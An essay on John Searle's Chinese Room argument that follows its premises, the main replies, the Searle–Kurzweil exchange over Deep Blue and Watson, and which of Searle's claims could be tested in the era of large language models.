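# John Searle's claim that computers cannot understand, judged in the era of large language models

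## Searle's argument that running a program is not enough for understanding

The Chinese Room is a thought experiment about whether a computer could understand language just by running a program. John Searle (1932–2025), a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, published it in 1980 to argue that no computer could, and he was still defending it thirty years later. The original paper appeared with commentaries by more than two dozen researchers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, it is probably the most widely discussed philosophical argument in cognitive science since Alan Turing proposed the Turing test in 1950. A machine passes that test if judges conversing with it by text cannot tell it from a person.

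### The target

In the late 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale were writing programs that answered questions about short stories. *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) explains them with two stories about a man who orders a hamburger in a restaurant. In the first, the hamburger arrives burned to a crisp and he storms out without paying. In the second, he is pleased with the hamburger and leaves a large tip. Any reader can infer, without being told, that he ate the hamburger only in the second story. Schank's programs could give the same answers because his team had supplied them with a "script", a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants.

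Searle accepted this as a research tool, but he objected to the claims that the machine literally understood the story and that its program explained how people understand stories. He added in a note that he was not attributing these claims to Schank himself. Schank had written in 1978 that one of his programs "understands stories", but he meant only that it could build a causal chain linking the events. Searle cited Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, as going further and claiming that computers have exactly the same kind of cognition as humans.

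Searle defined strong AI as the thesis that a suitably programmed computer literally understands and has other mental states. He accepted weak AI, the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. Neither term refers to how capable a machine is, so strong AI could be false even if a computer outperformed people at everything.

Searle uses three more terms in his argument. Syntax is the form of symbols and the rules for handling them by shape alone. Semantics is what the symbols mean or refer to. Intentionality, which as a technical term has little to do with intending, is the property of being about something, as a belief about hamburgers is about hamburgers.

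### The room, step by step

Searle asks us to imagine him locked in a room. He knows no Chinese and doubts he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. The rules identify symbols only by their shape, so he can follow them without knowing what any symbol means. A third batch comes with more English rules for choosing which Chinese symbols to hand back.

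Unknown to him, the people outside have names for all this. The first batch is the script, the second is the story and the third is the questions. What he hands back they call answers, and the English rule book they call the program. He is doing by hand what Schank's computer does electronically. (Turing had described something similar in 1948, a "paper machine" in which a person who need not know chess produces chess moves by following written instructions.)

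Searle then supposes that the rules are so good, and he is so practised at following them, that nobody could tell his answers from those of a native Chinese speaker. Because he grants flawless performance from the start, his argument does not depend on a computer eventually giving itself away. A program far more fluent than Schank's is therefore closer to the case he described and does not refute him.

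The people outside also pass in stories and questions in English, and he answers those too. From outside, the two sets of answers look equally good, but he knows what the English words mean and has no idea what the Chinese ones mean. Searle concluded that two performances can both pass the Turing test with understanding behind only one of them. Some critics asked how, on that view, he knew that other people understood anything, since he had only their behaviour to go on. He replied that the issue was what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we find out that they do.

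### What Searle concluded, and what he did not

Searle held that machines can think, because brains are machines and brains think. He thought a man-made machine could think too if it duplicated the relevant causes, perhaps even with a different chemistry, which he called an empirical question. He also granted that a digital computer could think, though he considered this trivially true, since we can describe almost anything, including a brain, as running some program. He denied only that anything could understand solely by running the right program.

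Searle was more careful about the second claim, that programs explain human understanding, than his reputation suggests. If the Chinese room argument works, it shows that running a program is not sufficient for understanding. He said it only suggested, and did not demonstrate, that programs contribute nothing to human understanding.

Searle argued that a brain has causal powers that a program lacks. By causal powers he meant whatever in the brain's physical workings produces understanding and consciousness. In a 1990 letter to The New York Review of Books, he compared the need for these powers to a requirement of flight. Aeroplanes do not need feathers, but they do need birds' capacity to overcome gravity. He said the point was tautological and that he hoped it sounded that way.

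A tautology gives a researcher nothing to look for. The biologist John Maynard Smith, answering the letter, asked what consciousness could depend on if it depended neither on what the brain's units are made of nor on how they are arranged. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland made a similar point that year in *Could a Machine Think?* (1990). An artificial mind presumably does not need some of the brain's powers, such as the power to smell bad when it rots. They argued that experiments must determine which powers matter, and that too little was known for anyone to be confident about the answer. Searle could accept most of this, because his claim that running a program is not enough for understanding does not require him to know what would be enough.

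### The three premises

Searle later recast the argument as a short proof. He gave a first version in *Can Computers Think?*, a chapter of a 1984 book, and insisted there that the result had nothing to do with the state of technology. The best-known version appeared in *Scientific American* in January 1990, where Searle, in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, set out three premises:

1. Programs are syntactic.
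2. Minds have semantics.
3. Syntax is not sufficient for semantics.

Searle concluded that programs are not sufficient for minds. The Chinese room now serves only to support the third premise. Searle liked to challenge opponents to say which of the three premises they rejected. When he put this to the philosopher Daniel Dennett in the 1990s, Dennett retorted that Searle had never replied in detail to dozens of published criticisms and just kept retelling the story. The challenge is still a good way to sort the objections.

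**Are programs purely syntactic?** They seem to be, in the sense that their rules don't mention what the symbols stand for. A rule in a simple program might tell a machine to print a 0, move one square to the left and erase a 1. But a running computer is also a physical object in which voltages cause other voltages. The philosopher David Chalmers made this point with a parody, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The argument fails because it moves from a claim about the recipe on the page to a claim about the baking.

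Searle answered this kind of argument in 1990. He agreed that hardware has causal powers. His own computers gave off heat and a humming noise, and he granted that it was logically possible for them to give off consciousness too, though he thought the idea scientifically out of the question. But the hardware would then be producing the consciousness, and according to strong AI the hardware is irrelevant.

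That leaves out a possibility that David Chalmers worked out in detail in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*. On his account, a machine runs a program only if its parts cause changes in one another in the pattern the program specifies, including the changes that would have followed if things had gone differently. This pattern is a causal structure, not just a string of symbols, and neurons and chips could share it. If understanding depends only on causal structure, running the right program is enough for it. A defender of Searle can still reply that understanding may need some further ingredient. Chalmers's objection therefore doesn't show that running a program produces understanding, but it does show that calling programs "syntactic" doesn't settle whether a machine running one understands.

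By 1992, Preston notes, Searle himself no longer found it so obvious that computers follow syntactic rules. He argued that computation, like money, is observer-relative, meaning that it exists only because people treat something physical in a certain way. On this view, even the molecules in a wall have some pattern that a person could interpret as a word processor. Critics, including Chalmers, replied that a wall lacks the reliable "if this, then that" structure of a real computer.

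Few people deny Searle's premise that minds have semantics, meaning that thoughts are about things. Dennett came closest. He held that when we ascribe beliefs to anyone, including ourselves, we are using a tool for predicting behaviour, not reporting an intrinsic property. He also suspected Searle of confusing having meaning with being conscious of having it. The suspicion has some basis, since Searle discusses consciousness as much as understanding in later statements of the argument. A reader who separates meaning from consciousness of it could accept that the room is not conscious of any meaning but leave open whether its symbols have meaning.

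Searle's argument depends on the premise that syntax is insufficient for semantics, which he regarded as a logical truth. To test it, he imagined getting bored in the room and treating the Chinese symbols as moves in a chess game, while someone at the window reads them as stock-market predictions. The symbols fit all these readings equally well, so he argued that they have no meaning of their own.

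The Churchlands thought that Searle was assuming what he needed to prove. Classical AI rested on the hypothesis that the right internal processing of symbols, suitably connected to inputs and outputs, would amount to thinking, and Searle's third premise assumes that this hypothesis is false. To show how little his thought experiment could add, they invented another, based on James Clerk Maxwell's 1864 suggestion that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A critic of Maxwell has a man wave a magnet about in a dark room. The room stays dark, so the critic concludes that electromagnetic forces are not sufficient for light. Yet Maxwell was right, and the man is producing electromagnetic waves, but he moves the magnet too slowly, by a factor of about 10<sup>15</sup>, for anyone to see them as light. The Churchlands concluded that we can't learn what light or meaning is from whether a room seems,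 to common sense, to contain it.

Searle replied that the two cases differ because physicists explain light by the causal properties of electromagnetic radiation, whereas symbols have no causal properties for later research to uncover, beyond triggering the next step of the program. This is a fair answer if computation is nothing but abstract symbols, but that takes us back to the first premise and to Chalmers's point that a running program is a causal process. The Churchlands agreed with Searle that the room did not understand Chinese and denied only that he had proved it.

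### The systems reply

The most common objection, which Searle associated with Berkeley, is that the man in the room is only part of a system. He corresponds to a computer's central processor, which carries out instructions. On this view, the whole system of man, rule book, scratch paper and stock of symbols understands Chinese.

Searle answered by imagining that the man memorises the rules and symbols, does all the calculations in his head and works outdoors. The whole system is now inside him, but he still understands no Chinese, so neither does the system. Searle also thought the systems reply implied that too many things understand. At some level of description a stomach processes information, and if a suitable input, output and program were enough for understanding, he saw no principled way to avoid crediting stomachs with it.

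Searle's answer that the man could memorise the whole system assumes that if the man does not understand, nothing in him does. Critics dispute this. The philosopher Jack Copeland pointed out that modules in our brains solve the equations that let us catch cricket balls, though we do not solve them ourselves. Others developed what is now called the virtual mind reply, which holds that running the program might create a new mind, distinct from both the man and the physical system as a whole, much as a games console can run a character with its own abilities.

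David Cole developed this idea by considering what the conversation would contain. If the people outside ask in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers will not be about Searle, because his memories and opinions play no part in producing them. If the same program also answered questions in Korean, with a different life story and a denial of knowing any Chinese, the behaviour would point to two minds, neither of which could be Searle's. His failure to understand would then be no evidence about whether those minds understood.

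Searle had anticipated some of this. He said that a supposed Chinese subsystem in the man's head would be nothing like the English one, because the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. But this describes only what the man knows, and the dispute is about whether anyone else is there to know more. The physicist Roger Penrose defended Searle on grounds of plausibility. He found it hard to believe that a person's activity could produce a disembodied understanding that never affects that person's own consciousness.

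The only positive evidence for the virtual mind is the fluent conversation, and Searle had already argued that fluent conversation can exist without understanding, so I don't think this establishes that there is a virtual mind. But Searle claimed to have shown that a program could never be sufficient for understanding. That claim requires ruling out a virtual mind, which his argument does not do. *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room* (Shaffer, 2009) similarly concludes that the argument relies on a very strong claim about what is possible, which nobody has proved.

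### The robot reply

Perhaps the room doesn't understand because it is sealed off from the world. People learn what hamburgers are by seeing, making and eating them. Putting the computer in a robot with a television camera and motorized limbs would let it deal with real hamburgers too.

Searle first observed that anyone who says the robot needs causal contact with the world concedes that understanding is not just a matter of manipulating symbols. He then imagined himself inside the robot's skull. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the arms and legs, but he knows none of this. When the robot picks up a hamburger, the camera gives him another symbol to process, but he still doesn't know what it means.

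Whether that answer is good depends on where meaning comes from. Around the time Searle was writing, many philosophers were beginning to think that a word or an inner state gets its meaning from its causal links to the things it represents. Roughly, a system has a concept of kiwis if it has an inner state connected in the right way to the presence of kiwis, even if the system doesn't know about the connection. If a theory of this kind is correct, the man's ignorance doesn't matter, because the relevant link runs from hamburgers to the robot's internal states. Jerry Fodor argued in 1980 that Searle had shown only that a little man in the head is the wrong sort of link. Fodor admitted that nobody yet knew what the right sort was.

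Searle rejected such theories. In his 1984 chapter he wrote that the robot's interactions with the world were irrelevant unless some mind represented them. The two sides therefore disagree less about robots than about meaning, and the thought experiment cannot decide between their theories because each side interprets it using its own. Searle still has an advantage on strong AI as he defined it. The philosopher Tim Crane thought that meaning might begin to arise once the world had some effect on the room, but he conceded that thinking could not then be symbol manipulation alone.

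### The brain simulator reply

Schank's programs worked nothing like a brain. Suppose instead that a program simulated every neuron firing in the brain of a native Chinese speaker as she read a story and answered questions about it. If she understands the story, it is hard to see why the simulation would not.

Searle found this an odd thing for a believer in strong AI to say, since the idea's appeal was that one could understand the mind without studying the brain. In reply, he imagined the man operating a vast set of water pipes instead, with one connection for each synapse in the speaker's brain. The man looks up which valves to turn, the water flows in the right pattern, and Chinese answers come out at the far end. The man does not understand Chinese, and Searle took it as obvious that the pipes don't either. He argued that a simulation copies the form of what neurons do but not their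 power to produce understanding, just as nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to get them wet.

By 1990 the dispute had turned to neural networks, systems of simple connected units that learn by adjusting the strength of their connections. The Churchlands, who had come to favour them, argued that such networks do not work by following rules for symbols and so escape Searle's argument. Searle answered by imagining a "Chinese gym" full of English speakers who each do the job of one unit and know no Chinese. He added that a conventional computer can carry out any computation that a network can, one step at a time. The Churchlands replied that no single neuron understands English either, and that a faithful gym would need at least 10<sup>14</sup> people, the populations of more than 10,000 Earths. They saw no reason to assume that such a gym, if someone did assemble it, could not think.

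Another objection is harder for Searle to answer because it starts with a person who certainly understands. Her neurons are replaced one by one with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did, until no neurons are left. Her behaviour never changes. In 1980, Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that Searle's view seemed to imply that she would keep talking just as before, but at some stage would stop meaning anything by it. This raises the questions of when that would happen and whether she would notice.

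Chalmers turned this into an argument about conscious experience. Suppose that chips and neurons produced different experiences. Then we could fit a silicon copy beside one of her brain circuits and switch back and forth between the two. Her experience might alternate between red and blue, yet every functional state would stay the same, so she could not mention the change or even think that something odd had happened. Chalmers considered this absurd, and concluded that experience depends on the pattern of causal interaction and not on the material. He used the same reasoning to reply to the rainstorm example. Rain and digestion depend on particular substances, so a computer can only simulate them. But if mental states depend only on causal pattern, a computer with the same pattern actually has those states.

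Chalmers's argument assumes that noticing a change is itself a matter of function. A follower of Searle can reject that assumption and accept the strange result that a person's understanding could fade with no outward sign and without her being able to report it. I find that result hard to accept, though it is not a contradiction. Chalmers's conclusion applies to programs that reproduce the causal organisation of a brain in fine detail, which Schank's restaurant programs did not do. It does not cover every program that gives good answers. He regarded behaviour as weak evidence of a mind, since a giant table of stored replies might produce the same behaviour with no mind behind it.

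## How Searle applied the argument to Kurzweil's forecasts, Deep Blue and Watson

Schank's programs did not copy the workings of a brain, but the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected later machines to do so. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he forecast that within about thirty years people would scan their brains, load the result onto computers and live on as software. Searle debated him in the autumn of 1998, shortly before the book came out, and then reviewed it. In 2011 he used the same argument about Watson, the IBM computer that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*

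### The 1998 panel

The debate took place at Telecosm, a technology conference that the writer George Gilder hosted at Lake Tahoe. William Dembski (2021), in *Are We Spiritual Machines? Are We Machines at All?*, recalls moderating the discussion of Kurzweil's book there. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, missed the panel but was sitting with Searle in the hotel bar afterwards when Kurzweil came over. Joy (2000) recounts in *Why the future doesn't need us* that the two men resumed their debate. Kurzweil said that people were going to become robots or fuse with them, and Searle answered that this couldn't happen because the robots couldn't be conscious.

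Joy was writing more than a year later and gave only the gist of what Searle had said. Searle's published claim was narrower. As in 1980, he allowed that an artificial machine could be conscious and denied only that faster computers or better programs would be enough to make one conscious.

### Deep Blue and the chess room

Searle's review, "I Married a Computer", appeared in The New York Review of Books on 8 April 1999. He assumed for the sake of argument that computers would do everything Kurzweil predicted, but said these successes were irrelevant to questions about consciousness and cognition. His main example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

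Deep Blue could examine 200 million positions a second. According to the press accounts Searle relied on, this let it follow possible moves and replies twelve levels deep, and in some positions as far as forty moves ahead. It then gave each final position a numerical score. A position in which it had lost its queen scored low, for example, and IBM said the scoring took account of about 8,000 factors. The machine worked backwards from these scores to score the earlier positions, and chose the move that led to the highest score. Searle concluded that Kasparov's real opponent was a team of engineers and programmers.

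Searle adapted the Chinese Room to chess to argue that Deep Blue did not understand the game. A man who doesn't know chess sits in a locked room and receives symbols. He doesn't know that they represent positions on a board. He looks up each one in a rule book and passes back other symbols. If the rule book is good enough, he wins, and the people outside conclude that he is a strong player, but he understands nothing of chess. Searle argued that Deep Blue was in the same position, since its symbols could equally have stood for baseball plays or dance steps. He therefore thought its victory was no more a blow to human dignity than a pocket calculator's arithmetic or a steel robot that could carry a football through any tackle.

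Kurzweil protested that he had discussed Deep Blue to contrast human and machine approaches to chess, not as evidence of superior intelligence. Searle replied by quoting the book, where Kurzweil had written that "one could say" Deep Blue was thinking through the implications of each move, and that Kasparov had lacked the time to think very much. Each man had a passage to support him. But Searle had aimed the chess room at the idea that Deep Blue was thinking at all, and Kurzweil did not defend that idea in his letter.

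### Simulation and duplication

Searle accused Kurzweil of confusing the simulation of a process with its duplication, which would have the same effects as the original. Even a perfect computer simulation of a stomach would not digest a real pizza. Searle argued that, in the same way, a computer that simulates the brain processes behind consciousness is not thereby conscious. Kurzweil expected that machines would insist they were conscious and that people would believe them. Searle replied that he could already program his own computer to print "I am conscious".

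Kurzweil replied in The New York Review of Books on 20 May 1999. He said that a properly designed artificial stomach could digest a pizza, and that he was describing a "functionally equivalent re-creation" of the brain's causal powers, not a mere simulation or the original brain. He added that doctors already used such replacements for parts of the nervous system to treat deafness and Parkinson's disease.

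The artificial stomach does not count against Searle, because it would digest food by doing chemically what a stomach does. That would make it a duplicate, like the artificial heart that Searle had offered as a model of how to proceed. In reply to the broader point, he said that "functionally equivalent" could mean either that a machine behaves as if it were conscious or that it has the inner states that consciousness consists of. His pocket calculator was functionally equivalent to him in producing answers to sums, and even better at it, but it did not produce the conscious thoughts he had while doing them. He said that Kurzweil's phrase only disguised this difference.

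This was a good objection, and Kurzweil had made it hard to answer by writing in the same letter that objective measurement cannot penetrate subjective experience. If so, no measurement of a re-created brain could show that it had experiences as well as the right behaviour. He needed an argument that a system with the brain's causal organisation would also have experiences, such as Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons with chips.

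According to Searle's review, Kurzweil asked what would stop surgeons from extending existing implants step by step until they had replaced the whole brain, while preserving the person's consciousness. Searle answered that this abandoned the book's main thesis, that only computation matters and people will be "software, not hardware". That is a fair complaint about Kurzweil's consistency, but Searle did not say what would happen to the patient.

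Searle also claimed more than he could support. He admitted that he could not prove that a computer was not conscious, any more than he could prove that his chair was not, but he said that "purely neurobiological reasons" ruled the idea out. Later in the review he wrote that we have very little idea how the brain produces consciousness. Without knowing that, he had little basis for ruling out on neurobiological grounds that anything else produces it. This objection does not apply to his more modest statement that greater computing power gives us no reason to think a machine is conscious.

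### Neural networks and copies of the brain

Kurzweil had pointed out that some machines use neural networks instead of manipulating symbols. Searle replied, as he had to the Churchlands, that a conventional computer can carry out any computation a network can. This time he supported the claim with the Church–Turing thesis, which is roughly that a Turing machine, a very simple device that handles only zeros and ones, can solve any problem that has a step-by-step solution.

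In his book, Kurzweil misstated the thesis as the claim that step-by-step procedures can solve every problem a human being can solve. He took this to support the view that human and machine intelligence are essentially equivalent. Searle was right to correct him, because the thesis concerns what such procedures can do and leaves open whether all human thinking consists of them.

Searle's reply works against anyone who thinks a network understands because of what it computes, but not against someone who thinks the physical network matters, with its many parts acting on one another at once. Kurzweil took the second position in a longer response, published in 2002 in an anthology also called *Are We Spiritual Machines?* Amara Angelica posted extracts before publication in *RE: Tech Review contra Kurzweil and self as software* (2001). In them, Kurzweil agreed with Searle that orderly, sequential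 processing of symbols cannot recreate true thinking, but he said engineers can build machines in other ways. They had already made detailed replicas of clusters of neurons that reproduced their parallel and partly analogue workings, and he cited Lloyd Watts's model of a large part of the human auditory system. In his view, this work had nothing to do with manipulating symbols and recreated the causal powers Searle was asking for.

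The two men now agreed more than their tone suggests, since Searle also allowed that an artificial brain with the right causal powers would be conscious. They still disagreed about how anyone could tell which powers were right. Kurzweil had complained in his letter that Searle ignored his primary thesis, that engineers would learn to organise computing power by studying the brain in microscopic detail. Searle replied that the book contained virtually nothing on how the brain's electrochemistry could produce consciousness. Kurzweil had also created a problem for his own position, since people cannot expect to survive as software on any hardware they like if a copied brain thinks because of the special hardware that runs it.

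### Intelligence and computation as observer-relative

Searle thought that a deeper confusion lay behind all this, between observer-relative things, such as money, and observer-independent things, such as mountains, which exist whatever anyone thinks about them. He argued that "intelligence" can be meant in either sense. In the observer-independent sense, he was more intelligent than his dog because he could solve problems using mental processes that the dog lacked. A calculator has no mental processes, so it cannot be intelligent in this sense. In the observer-relative sense, people can properly call a calculator more intelligent than a mathematician because it gets better results. Searle accepted this use as a metaphor, but he thought researchers had mistaken it for a scientific term. He suggested "simulated cognition" as a better name than "artificial intelligence".

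He also repeated his view that computation in machines is observer-relative. A person who adds two and two is literally computing, but a machine that does so is only a circuit whose voltages people interpret as numbers. Searle's clearest example compares two technologies that Kurzweil had discussed together. One, a neural implant for Parkinson's disease, affects the brain regardless of what anyone thinks. In the other, researchers used strands of DNA to plot a salesman's route that never goes through the same city twice, but the strands stood for cities only because the researchers said so.

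Searle thought Kurzweil's entire argument assumed that computing is the main thing people do, and he called this distinction fatal to it. Kurzweil did not address the distinction in his letter, and Searle treated his silence on this and other points as telling. That was a little unfair, because Kurzweil kept the letter short and referred readers to a longer reply online. The distinction also weakens Kurzweil's argument less than Searle thought. It bears on whether machines will have minds, but not on how a machine that gets better results will affect the people around it, which Kurzweil's book also covered.

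The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) did take up the point in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil*. He accepted that observers attribute beliefs and feelings to machines, but noted that a machine might attribute beliefs too. A machine that could attribute beliefs and feelings to itself would no longer need an outside observer, and he proposed that this self-attribution is the source of inner experience in both brains and computers. The idea is ingenious but seems to assume what it sets out to explain. Attributing a belief to yourself already involves having a thought about something, and Searle would ask how the machine came to have that thought.

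### What Kurzweil said about the man in the room

Kurzweil also gave a version of the systems reply. He wrote that the man is only the central processor, and that the understanding is spread across the program and the billions of notes the man would have to make. He compared this to his own brain: "I understand English, but none of my neurons do." He thought it contradictory to suppose that a computer could answer convincingly in Chinese without understanding the language, because a competent questioner would soon expose its lack of understanding. He also found the scale of the task absurd, since the man would need millions of years. Moravec estimated that each second of intelligent conversation would take about 50,000 years of work.

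Searle said that the numbers were irrelevant. He had never claimed that a person could really carry out the program, only that manipulating symbols does not produce meaning, however many steps it takes. He answered the objection that the man is only a part of the system by saying that if the man cannot get from the symbols to their meaning, neither can the whole computer. Searle gave no new reason to accept this claim, which the systems reply denies, and Kurzweil had no new evidence that the program and notes did understand.

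Kurzweil's criticism of Searle's wording was fair. Searle had written in the review that the man in the chess room understands nothing of chess because "he is just a computer", and Kurzweil accused him of assuming his conclusion. Searle answered that the man does not in fact know Chinese and could not learn it by carrying out a program. Stated this way, the argument does not assume its conclusion about the man.

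In the longer response, Kurzweil applied Searle's reasoning to brains. Searle had written that a computer works by manipulating symbols that are meaningless in themselves and "have only the meaning we have attached to them". Kurzweil replaced "computer" with "human brain" and "formal symbols" with the concentrations of neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between neurons. The altered passage implies that the brain understands nothing either. Since brains obviously do understand, he concluded that meaning must emerge from complex patterns of activity and could do so in machines too.

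The parody shows that a system can understand even if none of its parts means anything alone. But the analogy is imperfect, because nobody assigned a meaning to neurotransmitters. They act in the brain whether or not anyone interprets them, while Searle objected that a computer's symbols depend on an interpreter. He could also say that we know brains understand but don't know that computers do. He would still have no explanation of how brains understand, as he admitted.

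### Watson

In February 2011 Watson, a computer the size of a room, beat two *Jeopardy!* champions on television, including Ken Jennings, who had won 74 games in a row. Markoff (2011), in *Computer Wins on ‘Jeopardy!’*, reported that Jennings conceded by writing on his screen that he welcomed "our new computer overlords".

*The Brains Behind Watson* (Hardesty, 2011) describes how Watson worked, drawing on Boris Katz, an MIT researcher whose ideas IBM had used. Watson searched its stored texts in several ways at once. Some were simple keyword searches. Others broke sentences into three-part statements, such as "Tom has a jacket" and "the jacket has lapels", which are easy to match against a question. Together, these searches produced thousands of candidate answers. Katz thought the most important part of the design was Watson's ability to evaluate the candidates against one another.

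Watson's best-known mistake came at the end of the first game. The category was "U.S. Cities", and the clue asked for a city whose largest airport is named for a Second World War hero and its second largest for a battle of that war. Both human players answered Chicago. Watson answered Toronto, with 14 per cent confidence, compared with 11 per cent for Chicago.

Some critics built their case on such errors. The New Atlantis (2011) listed more than a dozen mistakes and other lapses. Asked for the anatomical oddity of an Olympic gymnast, Watson answered "leg", when the correct response was that he was missing one. The article concluded that Watson could not process language in a very sophisticated way, and Katz likewise took its blunders to show that it was not capable of anything like human cognition. A reader commenting on the article passed on a milder explanation from IBM. A *Jeopardy!*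 category doesn't always name the type of answer required, so Watson did not treat the category as specifying one, and it would have answered correctly if the clue itself had said "this US city". If so, the Toronto answer was partly the result of a design choice. Evidence of this kind also holds only until someone builds a system that doesn't make these mistakes.

Searle's case did not depend on them. Later that month he published an op-ed in The Wall Street Journal, "Watson Doesn't Know It Won on 'Jeopardy!'", which the blogger Brad Warthen quotes at length in *Just FYI*. In it, Searle retells the Chinese Room with himself as "the computer" and boxes of Chinese symbols as "the database".

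He then argues that no computer, "qua computer", has anything that he lacks in the room. He says it has only stocks of symbols and rules for manipulating them, a system for switching rapidly between zeros and ones, and the ability to process inputs and outputs. He summarizes the argument as "Symbols are not meanings" and concludes that Watson has no way to get from one to the other.

The man in the room makes no mistakes, so Searle could have published the same op-ed if Watson had answered every clue correctly. In a later comment, the critic at The New Atlantis noted that Watson did receive the state of the scoreboard. On Searle's view, the headline would still hold, because Watson could have stored the winning score without knowing that it had won, since the figures meant nothing to it.

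Much of the argument depends on the words "qua computer", because Searle's inventory is complete only for a computer considered as a handler of symbols. Watson was also a roomful of hardware whose parts acted on one another, so Chalmers's objection that a running program is a causal process applies here as it did in 1990. Searle's four-word summary is true, but few of his opponents had claimed that symbols are meanings. They claimed that a system that uses symbols in the right way could come to have meanings.

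Roger Schank, whose story programs Searle had criticized in 1980, later agreed with him about Watson. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schank said that Watson "doesn't know what it is saying".

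## Which of his claims were philosophical and which could be tested

Searle's case against Watson did not depend on how well it played, but evidence can bear on some of his other claims. We can treat a claim as a prediction if some observation would make it less likely, even without disproving it.

Searle's main conclusion, that running a program is not enough for understanding, is not a testable prediction. He allowed that a machine with no understanding could give the same answers as a person, so no answer from a machine could count against the conclusion. Critics can still dispute it by attacking its premises.

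Searle had cited Herbert Simon in 1980 as a believer in strong AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Simon and a fellow researcher, Eisenstadt, later made a similar distinction (2002). They defined "logical strong AI" as the thesis that a program that passes the Turing test will necessarily understand, and they thought Searle had refuted it. They defined "empirical strong AI" as the thesis that someone could program a computer that convincingly satisfies our ordinary criteria for understanding. They considered the evidence for this second thesis overwhelming and pointed to three existing programs, arguing that computers learn what words mean by linking them to things detected through sensory input.

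The distinction is useful, but the empirical thesis threatens Searle's claim less than it seems to. He granted from the start that a computer could meet the ordinary criteria if they concern only what a system does. If they also require the system to grasp meanings, the three programs are evidence only for someone who already accepts Simon and Eisenstadt's account of meaning. Simon and Eisenstadt said that nobody could settle the question without a definition of "understand" that provides a test, and the two sides disagree about the definition.

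### No limit on what computers could do

Searle assumed in Scientific American in 1990, as he had ten years earlier, that the man in the room gives perfect answers. In the 1990 article, the man replies, without knowing it, that his favourite colour is blue but that he also likes green a lot. In the 1999 review in The New York Review of Books, Searle granted every ability that Kurzweil expected computers to have.

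Fluent large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT, therefore don't refute any prediction Searle made. He doesn't deserve credit for predicting them either, because he granted these abilities only for the sake of argument.

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2013), in *AI prediction case study 3*, examined Searle's 1980 paper in a study of famous AI predictions. They agreed that it put no limit on performance, but they thought the intuitions behind it implied some forecasts. One was that the AI of the time, which manipulated symbols with suggestive labels such as "red" and "block", would not succeed. That approach did decline, though they did not claim that this vindicated Searle. A reader objected that the approach had failed because the number of possible inferences exploded, a problem Searle never mentioned. Searle had also said that nothing in his argument depended on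 the details of such programs.

Armstrong and his colleagues derived another forecast by imagining two teams racing to pass the Turing test, one using ordinary computers and the other using brain-like components. If only the second team's machine could really understand, and if understanding is harder to fake than to have, the second team should be more likely to win. The companies that built today's chatbots used ordinary digital chips. But Armstrong's group added the assumption that faking is harder, and Searle did not need it.

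### From "not sufficient" to "absent"

Searle often claimed more than his argument supported. In 1980 he wrote that a programmed computer understands exactly as much as a car or an adding machine does. He called its understanding "zero", whereas he considered his own understanding of German partial.

Even if a program is not sufficient for understanding, a machine that runs one could still understand, provided that something besides the program produces the understanding. Searle held that brains both run programs and understand. To conclude that a particular machine understands nothing, he needed a further premise, that nothing in its hardware produces understanding.

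In his 1990 reply to John Maynard Smith in The New York Review of Books, Searle said his result was only that running a program does not by itself guarantee a mind, not that "a computer can't be conscious". Elsewhere he treated the premise needed for the stronger claim, that computers lack the brain's power to cause consciousness, as something everyone knows. In his 1980 paper, he mentioned a computer that Joseph Weizenbaum had designed using a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones, and called these the wrong kind of stuff to have thoughts about anything. Searle (1998) wrote that brains cause consciousness in a way that elbows, livers, television sets, cars and commercial computers do not.

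In 1999, Searle appealed to neurobiology and also said that nobody had designed computers to be conscious. The point about design is weak, because nobody designed brains to be conscious either. The neurobiological premise could in principle be tested. If scientists discovered which properties of neurons produce understanding, they could check whether chips have them too.

Searle gave a better argument in answer to a reply that combined several earlier ones. The reply involved a robot that behaves just like a person and whose computer simulates every synapse of a human brain. Searle agreed that we would find it rational, even irresistible, to think the robot had a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. But he argued that we would be inferring a mind only to explain the behaviour, and would lose our reason to do so once we learned that a program explained it. In his May 1999 answer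 to Kurzweil in The New York Review of Books, he said that once you know a computer works by shuffling symbols, its behaviour is no evidence at all of consciousness.

If he was right about this, we have no reason to believe that the machine understands, but that doesn't give us a reason to believe that it doesn't. The argument may also prove too much, because a complete account of someone's neurons might explain everything she says without mentioning understanding, and we would not conclude that she understands nothing. Searle could answer that we know brains produce minds. He thought we ascribe minds to apes and dogs partly because they have eyes, noses and skin like ours, made of similar material. That similarity is a good reason to be more confident that dogs have minds than that chips do, but it doesn't show that chips can't have them.

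### Claims that evidence could bear on

At least three of Searle's other claims were open to evidence, though two of them are very hard to check.

| Claim | Year | What would test it | How it stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials unlike the brain's might produce understanding | 1980 | Building an artificial brain from other materials and finding out whether it understands | Open, with no agreed way to detect understanding |
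| People would stop ascribing a mind to a humanlike robot once they knew it ran a program | 1980 | Asking people who know that a humanlike system is a program | Doubtful as a forecast, though the surveys concern chatbots and not robots |
| Artificial consciousness in nonbiological materials is "most unlikely" until we know how the brain produces it | 1999 | A conscious machine arriving before that knowledge does | Open, with no agreed test for consciousness |

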